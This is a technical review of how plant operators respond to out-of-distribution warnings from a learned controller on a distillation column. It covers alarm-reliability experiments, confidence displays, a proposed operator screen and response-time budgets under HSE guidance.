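In the first experiment, 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, they answered about 16% of alarms when the PPV (the share of alarms that were correct) was 10%, and nearly all of them when it was 70% or 90%. The PPV accounted for about 54% of the variation in response rates that other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial η² = 0.54).

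Few people responded at close to the 16% average rate. Of the 12 people in that group, seven ignored at least 90% of the alarms, four answered about a fifth, and one answered almost all. Even when half of the alarms were correct, four of 12 people ignored nearly all of them. Operators on different shifts at a plant could therefore respond quite differently to the same warning.

Participants completed more chemical orders when the PPV was 50% or less, because ignoring alarms left them more time. Ignoring them was sensible, since participants could not tell true alarms from false ones and the penalty was the same for missing a true alarm as for responding to a false one. It would be much less sensible in a plant where a missed fault does far more harm than a needless response.

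### What a check changes

The second experiment let 80 new participants check whether an alarm was true. The check took about eight seconds, interrupted the ordering task and always gave the right answer. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants checked most alarms, and nobody ignored 90% or more of them.

As a result, participants made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They judged 98% of alarms correctly when the PPV was 10%, but only 82% when it was 70%, because they trusted the more reliable alarm enough to skip some checks. But checking took time, and participants in the groups with a PPV of 50% or less completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

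People also became sensitive to misses. When the share of green lights that were wrong rose from 2% to 7%, they went from checking none of the green lights to checking about 40% of them.

In the third experiment, with 60 participants, each check took about 14 seconds. This reduced the checking of alarms only slightly (partial η² = 0.034), and checking remained the most common response at every PPV up to 70%. Adding a task had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 participants also had to open and close valves in a set order to replace coolant. At a PPV of 10%, participants ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. At 30%, checking was still the most common response. With the added task, the same rise in wrong green lights increased checks of green lights to only about 9%.

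Workload is a concern for OOD warnings because many of them will sound during plant upsets, when operators are busy. Operators might check the warnings carefully on a quiet night but ignore them during an upset.

Plant operators would behave differently from the students in these experiments. The students answered an alarm with a click or two, while taking over a column takes work and may reduce production, so operators would probably comply less. On the other hand, operators know that a missed fault can be expensive. The students also made a decision every ten seconds or so and knew the alarm's exact reliability, whereas a column's operator might get a few warnings a week and never learn the PPV.

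### Warnings graded by likelihood

A *likelihood alarm* has two or more levels of warning, each with a different probability of being true. Red might mean a fault is probable, and yellow that one is possible. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988 with people who were also doing a tracking task, which meant keeping a marker on target. Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that the graded alarm did not affect tracking, but helped people deal with the alerts when tracking was difficult.

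*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) provides the strongest support for likelihood alarms. The study compared a likelihood alarm, which has graded warning levels, to an ordinary single-level alarm. It tested each with and without a way to check the alarms. People trusted the graded alarm more, complied more with its red level, and did better at both the alarm task and the other task. Being able to check improved decisions with both systems, but reduced performance on the other task only with the ordinary alarm.

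Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk report in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that the ordinary alarm was correct 43% of the time and people answered about 70% of its warnings. The graded system's red alarms were correct 88% of the time, and people answered 99% of them. Its yellow warnings were correct 29% of the time, and people answered 31% of them. With the graded system, people ignored more warnings overall, but the ones they ignored were more often false.

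Wiczorek and colleagues then compared this three-stage system (green, yellow and red) with a four-stage one that added amber. They tested 44 master's students on the simulated plant, who could not check whether a warning was correct. Of every 100 containers, 30 were bad, and each system gave 68 warnings. The last two columns are estimates from the response counts, assuming that people could not tell true warnings from false ones of the same colour.

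| System | Warnings answered (share of that colour correct) | Needless repairs | Bad containers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | Red: 38 of 68 (43%) | 22 | 14 |
| Three stages | Red: 16 of 16 (88%); yellow: 12 of 52 (29%) | 10 | 12 |
| Four stages | Red: 16 of 16 (88%); amber: 12 of 18 (50%); yellow: 1 of 34 (18%) | 9 | 10 |

People made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with the ordinary alarm, and fewer still with four (partial η² = 0.71), mainly because they made fewer needless repairs (partial η² = 0.22). The number of missed faults did not differ significantly, but with about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest difference.

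The fourth stage may not have caused the improvement. Participants ignored nearly every yellow warning, treating it as green, and answered most of the amber and red ones, so they may in effect have reduced the four stages to two. An ordinary alarm that sounded only for the amber and red cases would give 34 warnings, about 23 of them correct. If people answered them all, they would make 11 needless repairs and miss seven bad containers, which is about as good as the four-stage result. Wiczorek and colleagues raise this possibility and planned further experiments to test it.

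Wickens and Colcombe found that adding a "maybe" level to a one-level alert did not make pilots faster or more accurate overall. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a display of nearby aircraft for possible conflicts. In the first experiment, the extra level increased their tracking error by about 7%. Several of its harmful effects appeared when tracking was difficult, which is where Sorkin and colleagues had found a benefit.

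A likely reason is that the grading added little information. In the first experiment, the single-level alert was correct 78% of the time and the graded alert's top level 81%. In the second, the figures were 72% and 71%. The Berlin system's red level was correct about twice as often as the ordinary alarm, so people had much more reason to treat it differently.

The cockpit study also compared alert thresholds. The first experiment's single-level alert produced equal numbers of false alarms and misses, while the second's produced four times as many false alarms. Pilots in the second experiment detected conflicts much more accurately and had 11% less tracking error, apparently because they could rely on there being no conflict when the alert was silent. Wickens and Colcombe therefore favour a low threshold, although they could not fully explain the gain in accuracy. They also warn against applying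 the result to much lower thresholds, because about 70% of their alerts were still correct. The result therefore gives little support for an OOD warning with a PPV of 8%.

*Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey) reports two studies that combined likelihood alarms with information for checking whether an alarm was valid. Likelihood alarms lost their advantage over ordinary alarms when checking was made more demanding. Changing the proportions of the different warnings did not affect performance either.

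### Support in a simulated formaldehyde plant

A warning also has to lead to the right action. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues studied this in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), using a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87.

The participants were in four groups, each with more support than the last. The first had an ordinary alarm list and paper procedures. The second had rationalized alarms, with non-critical ones filtered out. The third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI system that detected faults early, described the likely consequences and listed recovery steps. Everyone dealt with three faults, two of which affected the pressure in the methanol tank. The third affected the reactor's cooling and caused a flood of alarms, and participants had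 to keep the reactor from overheating until the end of an 18-minute run.

AI support helped with the two simpler faults, where the fourth group reacted and recovered faster than the third and had fewer alarms. During the alarm flood, the fourth group acknowledged more alarms than the third but was not significantly better at avoiding failure (p = 0.176). Rationalized alarms reduced failures during the flood compared with the ordinary list (p = 0.034). The evidence for this is fairly weak, because it was one of 31 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would probably reach p < 0.05 by chance.

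Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. For the alarm flood, the models ranked the groups differently:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Rationalized alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Plus on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Plus AI support | 31% | 45% |

The regression appears to treat the group as a single number from 1 to 4, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall from one group to the next, so it is poor evidence that each addition helped. The only finding common to both models is that the group without any support did worst.

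The time people took to switch the relevant control to manual did not predict success in either model, so a fast response to a warning is a poor measure of whether the warning worked. The number of alarms was a strong predictor, but people who were losing control of the plant would also have set off more alarms.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator with 47 participants to compare on-screen procedures with and without AI suggestions. It reports that the suggestions lowered perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation. The two studies share researchers and scenarios, and possibly participants, so they may not be independent evidence.

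The AI system in this experiment has a safeguard that would suit a learned controller. A reinforcement-learning agent calculates an exact setting for a valve or pump, and a separate probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge, calculates a range for that setting. If the agent's setting is outside the range, the operator sees only the range and the procedure. The operator gets usable advice without having to judge a warning about the agent.

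Neither study shows how people respond to false warnings, because every scenario contained a real fault. The designers had also written procedures for these faults. An OOD warning may concern a condition nobody anticipated, so the benefits of AI support with the simpler faults might not carry over.

### Warnings that operators cannot confirm at once

The column's checks are slower and less certain than the Berlin check, which gave a definite answer in eight seconds. Comparing thermometers takes a minute or two, phoning the upstream unit takes a few minutes more, and a laboratory result may take hours. Even if operators confirm that the feedstock has changed, they still do not know whether the setpoint is wrong.

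A quick, imperfect check could still be worth making. Suppose the upstream unit reports a change of feedstock after 80% of correct warnings and 10% of false ones. Such a report then raises the chance that the warning is correct from 8% to about 41%. Manzey and colleagues did not test imperfect checks, so it is uncertain whether one like this would keep operators from ignoring the warnings.

Until the answer arrives, the operator needs a fixed response that costs little. When alarms cannot be checked and misses are serious, Manzey and colleagues recommend clear and binding instructions to respond to every alarm, as pilots do with collision-avoidance alarms. On the column, holding the reflux at its last setpoint fits this advice better than a full takeover. If holding it for ten minutes costs 100 euros, then by the inequality above it is worth doing at every warning if it prevents a loss of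 more than 1,150 euros when the warning is correct. A takeover that costs 2,000 euros would have to prevent a loss of more than 23,000 euros. But operators will not keep responding every time if there are hundreds of false alarms a year and each one also means ten minutes of extra work.

Grading the warning is harder to justify. The Berlin researchers knew how often each colour was correct because they controlled the faults. The column has trouble twice a year, so its engineers would need many years to confirm that red warnings are correct more often than yellow ones. Without that evidence, the colours would show only that one score is higher than another. A continuous display of confidence has the same problem.

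Operators will form their own estimate of how reliable the warnings are, and it may be too low. They may count a warning as false because nothing bad followed, even when it was correct and they prevented damage by holding the setpoint. They may also fail to notice when the detector misses a problem. If fouled trays make the controller perform badly for a month without a warning, an operator may blame the feed and still assume that no warning means no problem. Compliance with warnings would then fall further than the detector's accuracy justifies, while reliance on their absence would stay too high. Engineers could correct both impressions by investigating warnings and periods of poor performance, then telling each shift what they found, including the cases they could not resolve.

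## What to show on the operator's screen

Operators see the controller's display throughout their shift, but only occasionally get a warning or a report on a past one. The display's designers must decide whether to plot the out-of-distribution (OOD) score continuously or show an indicator only when it rises, and whether to express it as a number, a colour or a word. They can show one overall score or the measurements behind it, and the text can describe the plant's condition or tell the operator what to do.

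No published experiment appears to have tested these display choices on working plant operators using a learned controller. The closest evidence comes from experiments with pilots, students and online volunteers using other decision aids. In several of these, the researchers controlled how often the aid was right, so they could display a confidence level that matched its accuracy, but a plant's engineers rarely know how often their controller is right.

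### A continuous trend or a cue

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a continuously updated display with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only that the network was 70% reliable overall. The others saw a graph of its confidence in its current advice and its previous few pieces of advice.

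Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Price (2012) reviews this experiment in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, a Clemson University dissertation, and adds that pilots without the graph made twice as many errors.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) points out a drawback of the graph. Many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct. Operators of the column would be doing the same if they switched off the controller whenever the score was high, which in the earlier example would be needless in 200 of 218 flagged hours. The experiment also doesn't show how much attention the graph took. The pilots had to watch another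 panel for equipment failures, and Price notes that both groups missed every failure.

The pilots had a reason to look at the graph because they had to decide what to do about ice on approach after approach. A column operator may go days without having to make a decision about the controller, and may not look at a trend often enough for it to help.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested what happens when people stop using such information. In an online experiment, 116 people supervised a simulated drone that checked a road for potholes. At each of up to 30 checkpoints, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in bad weather. The images were designed so that people would be right more than 75% of the time. An indicator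 always showed the automatic inspection's current reliability.

The software inferred over-trust if a participant chose automatic inspection when manual inspection would have been better, and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. It then gave a brief cue, which was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or the message "This choice might not be a good idea," depending on the group. People who received no cue did not change their behaviour while over-trusting the drone, even though the indicator was in view. The cues changed people's choices, but only one of the four cue groups did significantly better than the no-cue group on the study's measure of detection accuracy.

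Okamura and Yamada's *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* reports a similar experiment with 70 people, in which a simple cue also helped those who trusted the drone too little.

A plant could not easily copy this method. For Okamura and Yamada, a person over-trusts the automation by relying on it when P_man, the person's chance of doing the task correctly, is higher than P_auto, the automation's chance. They set P_auto themselves and could estimate P_man from the design of the images. When the lighter feedstock reaches the column, nobody knows either value. The operator's trust is also harder to infer, because a controller left on after a check looks the same as one that nobody has checked. A cue for the column would therefore have to depend on the OOD score alone.

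Such cues can appear often even if they take up little time. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that warnings for a robot's learned policy were active in less than 5% of steps in undisturbed runs, but started between three and six times per run.

Okamura and Yamada cite driving studies in which constantly showing an automated car's uncertainty helped drivers keep an appropriate level of trust. However, *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that continually monitoring such information can increase workload. For the column, engineers could put the trend on a secondary screen and use a cue to prompt the operator to open it. The drone experiments support adding a cue to a continuous indicator, although their participants were members of the public doing a short task.

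### Numbers, colours and categories

In the first of Price's two experiments on how to display confidence, 29 people looked at confidence levels of 25%, 50% and 75% on 11 displays, including numbers, bars, pie charts, colours, words and cartoon faces. They rated each level as 1, 2 or 3, sometimes while also doing a matching task. Without the matching task, they took 1.52 seconds to read a colour on its own and 1.12 seconds to read a number. During the matching task, they took 1.60 seconds to read a pie chart that included the number and 1.98 seconds to read one that didn't.

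Differences of less than half a second matter little to someone supervising a column, but the result for colour points to the more general problem that people have to remember what each colour means. On a control screen, red usually signals an alarm, so using it for high confidence would be confusing.

The second experiment tested whether the displays improved decisions. Each of 100 people had 45 seconds to choose the best of 15 prescription insurance plans, and a computer recommended one. They could accept the recommendation, reject it or look at some alternatives first. Four groups of 20 saw the computer's confidence as a number, a pie chart, a word or a face, and a fifth group saw no confidence level. In half the trials, the recommendations were correct as often as the stated confidence implied.

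The type of display had no significant effect on trust, accuracy or speed. The table shows how readily people accepted recommendations, on a scale from 1 (rejected outright) to 4 (accepted without looking further), in the trials where confidence matched accuracy.

| Share of recommendations that were correct | With a confidence display | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.10 | 2.19 |
| 50% | 2.62 | 2.49 |
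| 75% | 3.15 | 2.94 |

People without a display also accepted poor recommendations less readily than good ones, presumably because they could judge them from the table of plans. The groups with displays distinguished good from bad slightly more sharply. However, Price analysed the group without a display separately, so the study did not directly test most of these differences. With only 20 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the displays.

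Price suggests that confidence information might not help when a task is hard because people lack time and attention rather than information. Choosing among 15 plans in 45 seconds is hard mainly for lack of time, so another item to read is of little use. An operator in the middle of a plant upset has the same problem.

People may not make full use of a confidence level even when it is accurate. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss asked 41 students to find a target in radar images that appeared for one second. After each image, a coloured bar with a number showed an aid's confidence that a target was present. The confidence levels were 75%, 50% and 25%, and each matched the percentage of images at that level that contained a target.

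The students reported more targets when the aid's confidence was higher, as they should have, but they did so even when the image was empty. When an image was clear and had no target, they still reported one 63% of the time at 75% confidence and 26% of the time at 25% confidence. Based on the reported averages, they were right about 70% of the time at both levels. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had ignored the image and answered "target" when the bar showed 75% and "no target" when it showed 25%.

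How the researchers described the aid also made a difference. They told some students that it was an advanced system and others that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid was 75% confident, the first group reported a target in 20.3 of 24 images and the second in 17.8, though the difference was only borderline significant. An impressive product name on a control screen could have a similar effect.

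Tatasciore and colleagues also cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image, with advice from an aid. The aid showed its certainty as a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage, and none of these formats improved how people used it. As with graded alarms, the format seems to matter less than whether the information separates good advice from bad.

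A percentage on the column's screen would imply an accuracy that nobody has measured. A phrase such as "unusual combination of feed rate and temperature" is less precise, but the engineers can check it against the data historian.

### Uncertainty bands on a hydrogen forecast

The screen can also show uncertainty as a band around a forecast, in units the operator already uses. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed such a display for control rooms that supervise the fuelling of ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen can ignite when it makes up 4% or more of the air, and an independent shutdown system stops the operation at that limit. The forecast is meant to give operators time to act before the shutdown.

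An ensemble of seven networks estimates the leak rate from sensor readings in the ten seconds after hydrogen appears. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, then uses the estimate to forecast the concentration throughout the compartment. The operator sees a map of the forecast and another of its uncertainty.

Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested the models on 32 releases in a 5.8-metre channel, ten of them simulated. In the test data, the 95% bands contained 99.0% of the measurements, and the 50% bands contained 88.3%. The bands were therefore wider than necessary, which they consider acceptable because overconfidence would be more dangerous.

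A very wide band gives the operator little help. The average 95% band was 12.8 percentage points wide, more than three times the 4% limit, and even the 50% band averaged 4.4 points. The bands may be narrower at low concentrations, where the operator has to decide, but the paper gives only averages. Engineers should check how wide a band is near the limit that matters, as well as how often it contains the right answer.

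The map can also show too little uncertainty, because the Gaussian process receives only the networks' average estimate of the leak rate, not the spread among them. The networks severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram a second, for which they had few training examples. Suppose they estimate a leak of 1.2 grams a second as 0.5. The training data include many leaks near 0.5, so the map would probably show too low a concentration with a fairly narrow uncertainty band. The design includes separate warnings for disagreement among the networks and for out-of-distribution inputs, but the team has not yet built the monitor to detect those inputs.

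Flehmig and colleagues recommend involving operators in development from the start so that they understand what the uncertainty means. If that is impractical, they say, operators need training to interpret it, or the system needs an extra layer that flags highly uncertain forecasts as potentially unreliable. The advice is sensible, but they report no test of the display with operators.

### One score or the measurements behind it

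The experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues supports showing operators an aid's reasoning more than its confidence. The 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with an aid that recommended the right one 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, each recommendation was also labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. In half the missions, all the students saw more of the aid's reasoning, including the environmental factors it used and their expected effect on each vehicle.

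Seeing the reasoning made students more accurate and faster, and they reported a lower workload. The confidence labels had no overall effect, but when the label was "somewhat", students rejected more of both the wrong and the correct advice, took longer and reported a higher workload.

Explanations can also make people too ready to agree with the aid. In earlier experiments by two of the same researchers, more information about the aid's reasoning helped people accept correct advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. They also cite a study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which such information made people worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

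For an OOD warning, the closest equivalent to this reasoning is a list of the measurements that raised the score. Calculating the list is less straightforward than it sounds. With the standardized feed rate a and temperature b, the column's score can be split as

T² = a² + (b − 0.95a)² / (1 − 0.95²).

The first term measures how unusual the feed rate is, and the second measures how unusual the temperature is *for that feed rate*. The calculation can show that the two measurements don't fit together, but not which one is abnormal, because the split depends on which variable comes first. With the lighter feedstock, the feed rate contributes 4 and the temperature about 119. Swapping a and b gives an equally valid split, in which the temperature contributes about 2 and the feed rate about 120.

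The screen should therefore describe the mismatch without implying that either measurement is wrong. At 58 tonnes an hour, about 95% of recorded temperatures would be between 117.5 and 120 °C. Displaying that range beside the 112 °C reading shows the operator what is unusual and suggests checking the thermometer and the feed.

### A map of past operation

Engineers can show the same mismatch on a plot of two measurements. A plot of temperature against feed rate could shade the area covered by the historian's data and mark the column's present position, with a trail for the past two hours. With the lighter feedstock, the column's position would be well below the shaded area. At a feed rate of 66 tonnes an hour, it would be beyond the area's high-feed end, which suggests reducing the feed instead.

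A larger controller is harder to map, because twenty measurements make 190 pairs and an operator can't watch 190 plots. The screen could show only the pair with the largest mismatch, but the axes would then change from one warning to the next. Compressing the measurements with PCA instead can hide the problem, because it would place the lighter feedstock near the middle of normal operation.

A map of past operation would not show the fouled trays either, so the screen also needs to show whether the column is responding as the model predicts. None of the experiments described here tested such a map, so the case for using one is based only on reasoning.

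### Describing the condition or giving a command

A status display describes the situation, and a command display shows the person what to do. Sarter and Schroeder compared the two in an earlier icing experiment with 27 pilots, nine of whom had a status display, nine a command display and nine no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches.

Both status and command displays helped pilots when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work, such as process control, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The groups were small, but the result is relevant to OOD warnings, which are often wrong about whether the controller is in trouble and by definition concern unfamiliar conditions.

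A status message is also more likely to be true than an instruction such as "Take over", which implies that the operator or the fallback would do better than the controller. The score cannot show that. "Unusual temperature for this feed rate" describes only the readings, so it is true whether or not the controller is performing well. Operators may therefore be less likely to consider the warning false when nothing bad follows, although nobody seems to have tested this.

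An alarm still needs a response, and the hydrogen display combines a trend with recommended steps. While the forecast is well below the flammability limit, operators see only the trend. As it approaches the limit, the system recommends preventive steps such as slower fuelling or more ventilation, and the operator decides whether to take them. Flehmig and colleagues advise operators to act conservatively when uncertainty is high, which means taking a preventive step rather than waiting.

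That advice works for hydrogen because extra ventilation is clearly the cautious choice and does little harm if the forecast was wrong. For the column, neither direction is clearly cautious, because too much reflux can flood it and too little lets the product drift off specification. Holding the reflux steady usually does little harm, but it is not always right. The alarm should therefore show the condition first, then the holding response from the plant's written procedure.

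### A display for the column

This display puts two lines of text beside the controller's on/off status on the column's main screen. The first compares the current readings with those in the historian. The second compares the column's behaviour with an older model that the engineers have kept unchanged. This model predicts the temperature near the top of the column from the feed, steam and reflux, without using the latest temperature reading, so a gradual change can accumulate. Selecting either line opens a page with the map and the trends of both scores.

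| Stage | Text on the main screen | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running: 55 tonnes an hour, 117.5 °C | "Feed and temperature: usual combination. Column response: as predicted." | Status, in a neutral colour |
| Slow drift: three weeks of fouling | "Feed and temperature: usual combination. Column response: top temperature 1.5 °C above prediction (weekly average)." | Status for the operator, and an entry in the engineers' log |
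| Sudden excursion, first two high scores | "Temperature 117 °C. Usual at 58 t/h: 117.5–120 °C." The reading updates each minute. | Status, without sound |
| Sudden excursion, third high score in a row | "Unusual temperature for feed rate: 115 °C. Usual at 58 t/h: 117.5–120 °C. Reflux setpoint down from 46.4 to 40.0 t/h. Return reflux to 46.4 and hold. Compare nearby thermometers. Phone upstream unit." | Alarm |
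| After the operator responds | "Unusual temperature for feed rate since 02:14. Reflux held at 46.4 t/h." | Status |

The slow drift in this example adds 0.5 °C a week to the top temperature, so the difference reaches 1.5 °C after three weeks. The top line stays normal throughout, so the display needs the other line as well.

The sudden excursion begins at 02:10, with the column at 58 tonnes an hour and 119 °C. Lighter feed arrives, and the temperature falls by 1 °C a minute. Suppose the controller has learned the formula that depends only on temperature. It then lowers the reflux setpoint by 1.6 tonnes an hour each minute.

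| Time | Temperature | T² (limit 9.2) | Reflux setpoint without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | 119 °C | 4.1 | 46.4 t/h |
| 02:12 | 117 °C | 12.3 | 43.2 t/h |
| 02:14 | 115 °C | 41 | 40.0 t/h |
| 02:17 | 112 °C | 123 | 35.2 t/h |

With a timer that requires three high scores in a row, the alarm sounds at 02:14. An instruction to hold the *last* setpoint would then keep the reflux at 40.0, which is already too low. The display therefore stores the setpoint from before the excursion and includes it in the alarm. In this example, that setpoint is 46.4, which is right whether the feed has changed or the thermometer has drifted.

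The operator also needs to know whether holding the reflux is working. Pilots who saw updated confidence were more willing to reverse a first response that failed, so the display shows the product's purity and the pressure drop across the trays beside the held setpoint. A rising pressure drop would suggest that the column is starting to flood and needs less reflux.

The choices in this design have different amounts of support:

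| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| A cue in addition to a continuous trend | Experiments by Okamura and Yamada with online volunteers |
| A trend of the scores on a second page | McGuirl and Sarter found a benefit for pilots, but other studies of confidence information are mixed |
| The readings and their usual range | Indirect: Tatasciore and colleagues found that reasons helped students judge advice |
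| A description of the condition before any instruction | The comparison by Sarter and Schroeder, with nine pilots in each group |
| A fixed first response in the alarm | Alarm standards and advice from the Berlin alarm experiments |
| Words instead of a percentage | Reasoning: nobody has measured how often the controller fails at each score |
| The map, the separate line for column response and the stored setpoint | Reasoning only |

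Engineers could test the display with the column's own operators on a simulator before using it on the plant. The trials should include excursions in which the controller writes the right setpoint. If every warning accompanies a wrong setpoint, engineers can't tell whether operators have started to reject the controller's output automatically. Some trials should also simulate fouled trays while the display's top line reads normal, to check whether operators notice the line below it.

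## Taking over in time

The column's excursion began at 02:10, and four minutes later the alarm sounded and showed the operator which setpoint to restore. Many excursions will be less clear, and the operator will have to understand the problem and correct it within the *process safety time*, which runs from the start of an abnormal condition to the hazardous event that follows if nobody acts.

### The time budget

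Suppose a milder change of feed reaches the column, and the OOD score exceeds its threshold in only 60% of minutes. The controller raises the steam too far. If nobody acts, the pressure passes the column's design limit after 30 minutes. The alarm sounds after three high scores in a row, and the steps take these average times:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detection: the score triggers the alarm | 9 |
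| Noticing: the operator sees or hears it | 2 |
| Diagnosis: the operator compares thermometers and phones the upstream unit | 8 |
| Action: the operator takes over the steam loop and enters a lower setpoint | 3 |
| Plant response: the pressure stops rising | 10 |
| Total | 32 |

The response is two minutes too late because the timer that protects the operator from nuisance alarms uses up the whole margin. If the alarm sounded at the first high score, detection would take about 2 minutes and the total would be 25 minutes.

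Averages show only part of the problem. The last four steps take 23 minutes, so the alarm has to sound within 7 minutes. The chances below assume that each minute's score is independent and that the other steps always take the stated time.

| Alarm rule | Average total (minutes) | Chance that the alarm sounds within 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First high score | 25 | Over 99% |
| Three high scores in any five minutes | 28.5 | 82% |
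| Three high scores in a row | 32 | 54% |

The middle rule fits the budget on average but is too late in almost one excursion in five. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommends setting alarm levels so that operators can complete their response before the condition escalates. For an OOD score, that may mean a lower threshold and more false alarms.

Changing the order of the steps can save more time than changing the timer. If the operator restores the old steam setpoint before looking for the cause, diagnosis no longer delays the correction. The average total falls to 24 minutes even with three high scores in a row, and the chance of an alarm in time rises from 54% to 85%. This works only if the column can tolerate the old setpoint with the new feed.

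The two minutes for noticing hold only if the operator is at the console. In the HSE (2001) method for assessing staffing, assessors check whether the operator is ever away from the control room for longer than the shortest time in which an unrecoverable situation can develop. They also check how an absent operator would learn of an alarm and whether there is a backup.

An operator at the console can miss an alarm too. Human Factors 101, a website by a former HSE inspector, describes the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. A lightning strike had upset the plant, and several operators did not identify the liquid building up in a vessel. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

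### When the clock starts

Engineers can make a slow response look fast enough by starting the clock at the wrong moment. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote a standard that measures process safety time from the initial failure. Their own formula starts at the alarm:

PST = (PV_haz − PV_sp) / (rate of change of PV).

PV is the process variable that leads to the hazard, such as pressure. PV_haz is its value at the hazardous event, and PV_sp is its value at the alarm setpoint.

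For the column, the response takes 2 minutes too long whether engineers count from the change of feed (32 minutes needed, 30 available) or from the alarm (23 needed, 21 available). But if they mix the two starting points and compare the 23 minutes needed after the alarm with the 30 available after the change of feed, the operator wrongly appears to have 7 minutes to spare.

Akintoye and Harrow, of the engineering company Amec Foster Wheeler, simulated three faults on a xylene recovery column. They measured the time between alarm and limit for high compressor temperature (80 °C to 120 °C), high column pressure and low liquid level. All three times were well below the 20 to 30 minutes that the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191 recommended as the minimum for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. They concluded that alarms would not protect effectively against these faults. The faults included closed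 valves and a failed level transmitter, so a poor setpoint might leave the operator more time.

Their formula is hard to apply to an OOD alarm because T² has no value at which a vessel fails. Engineers have to simulate the pressure instead, which means starting from a specific fault, but the alarm is partly meant for faults that nobody has foreseen. They could estimate a worst case by simulating the controller moving each setpoint to either end of its permitted range as fast as its limits allow. The shortest time to a hazard would be a cautious basis for the budget, as long as the simulator is accurate under those conditions and the disturbance itself does not make matters worse.

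### When an operator's response counts as protection

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the operator's response as part of any alarm function that protects against a major accident, along with the sensors, the alarm and the equipment through which the operator acts. If a plant relies on this function to reduce risk by a factor of up to 10, the alarm needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary one. If the factor is above 10, the whole function counts as a safety instrumented system and has to meet the standard for such systems.

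A factor of 10 means one failure in every ten demands. In its guidance on control systems, HSE gives this as the typical failure rate for operators in a well-designed system. With exceptional care in alarm management, instructions and training, one failure in 100 may be achievable. The guidance also lists EEMUA 191's conditions for safety-related alarms, which the column's OOD alarm would struggle to meet:

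| Condition | The column's OOD alarm |
|---|---|
| The alarm system meets a recognised safety-integrity level | Hard to demonstrate, because engineers do not know how often the detector misses trouble |
| It is independent of the process control system, unless that system is also safety-related | No: it uses the same thermometer and flow meter as the controller |
| Operators have training and a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same | Partly: the first action is fixed, but the next depends on the cause |
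| The alarm stands out, has the highest priority and stays in view while active | Possible, but difficult to justify if most warnings are false |
| Someone has stated and verified the operator's workload and performance | Possible with simulator trials |

Several modest weaknesses can together remove most of the protection. Suppose the detector catches 90% of dangerous excursions and the operator responds correctly to 90% of its alarms. The response then succeeds in 81% of excursions, which reduces the risk by a factor of about 5. If only 54% of the alarms sound in time, the response succeeds in 44% of excursions, and the factor falls to 1.8.

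The column should therefore rely on its shutdown system, not the OOD alarm, for protection against a major accident. HSE notes that ordinary alarms still improve safety by helping operators correct problems before the safety systems have to act. The OOD alarm can realistically serve this purpose, but the operator then has less time to respond, because the shutdown system trips before the pressure reaches the design limit.

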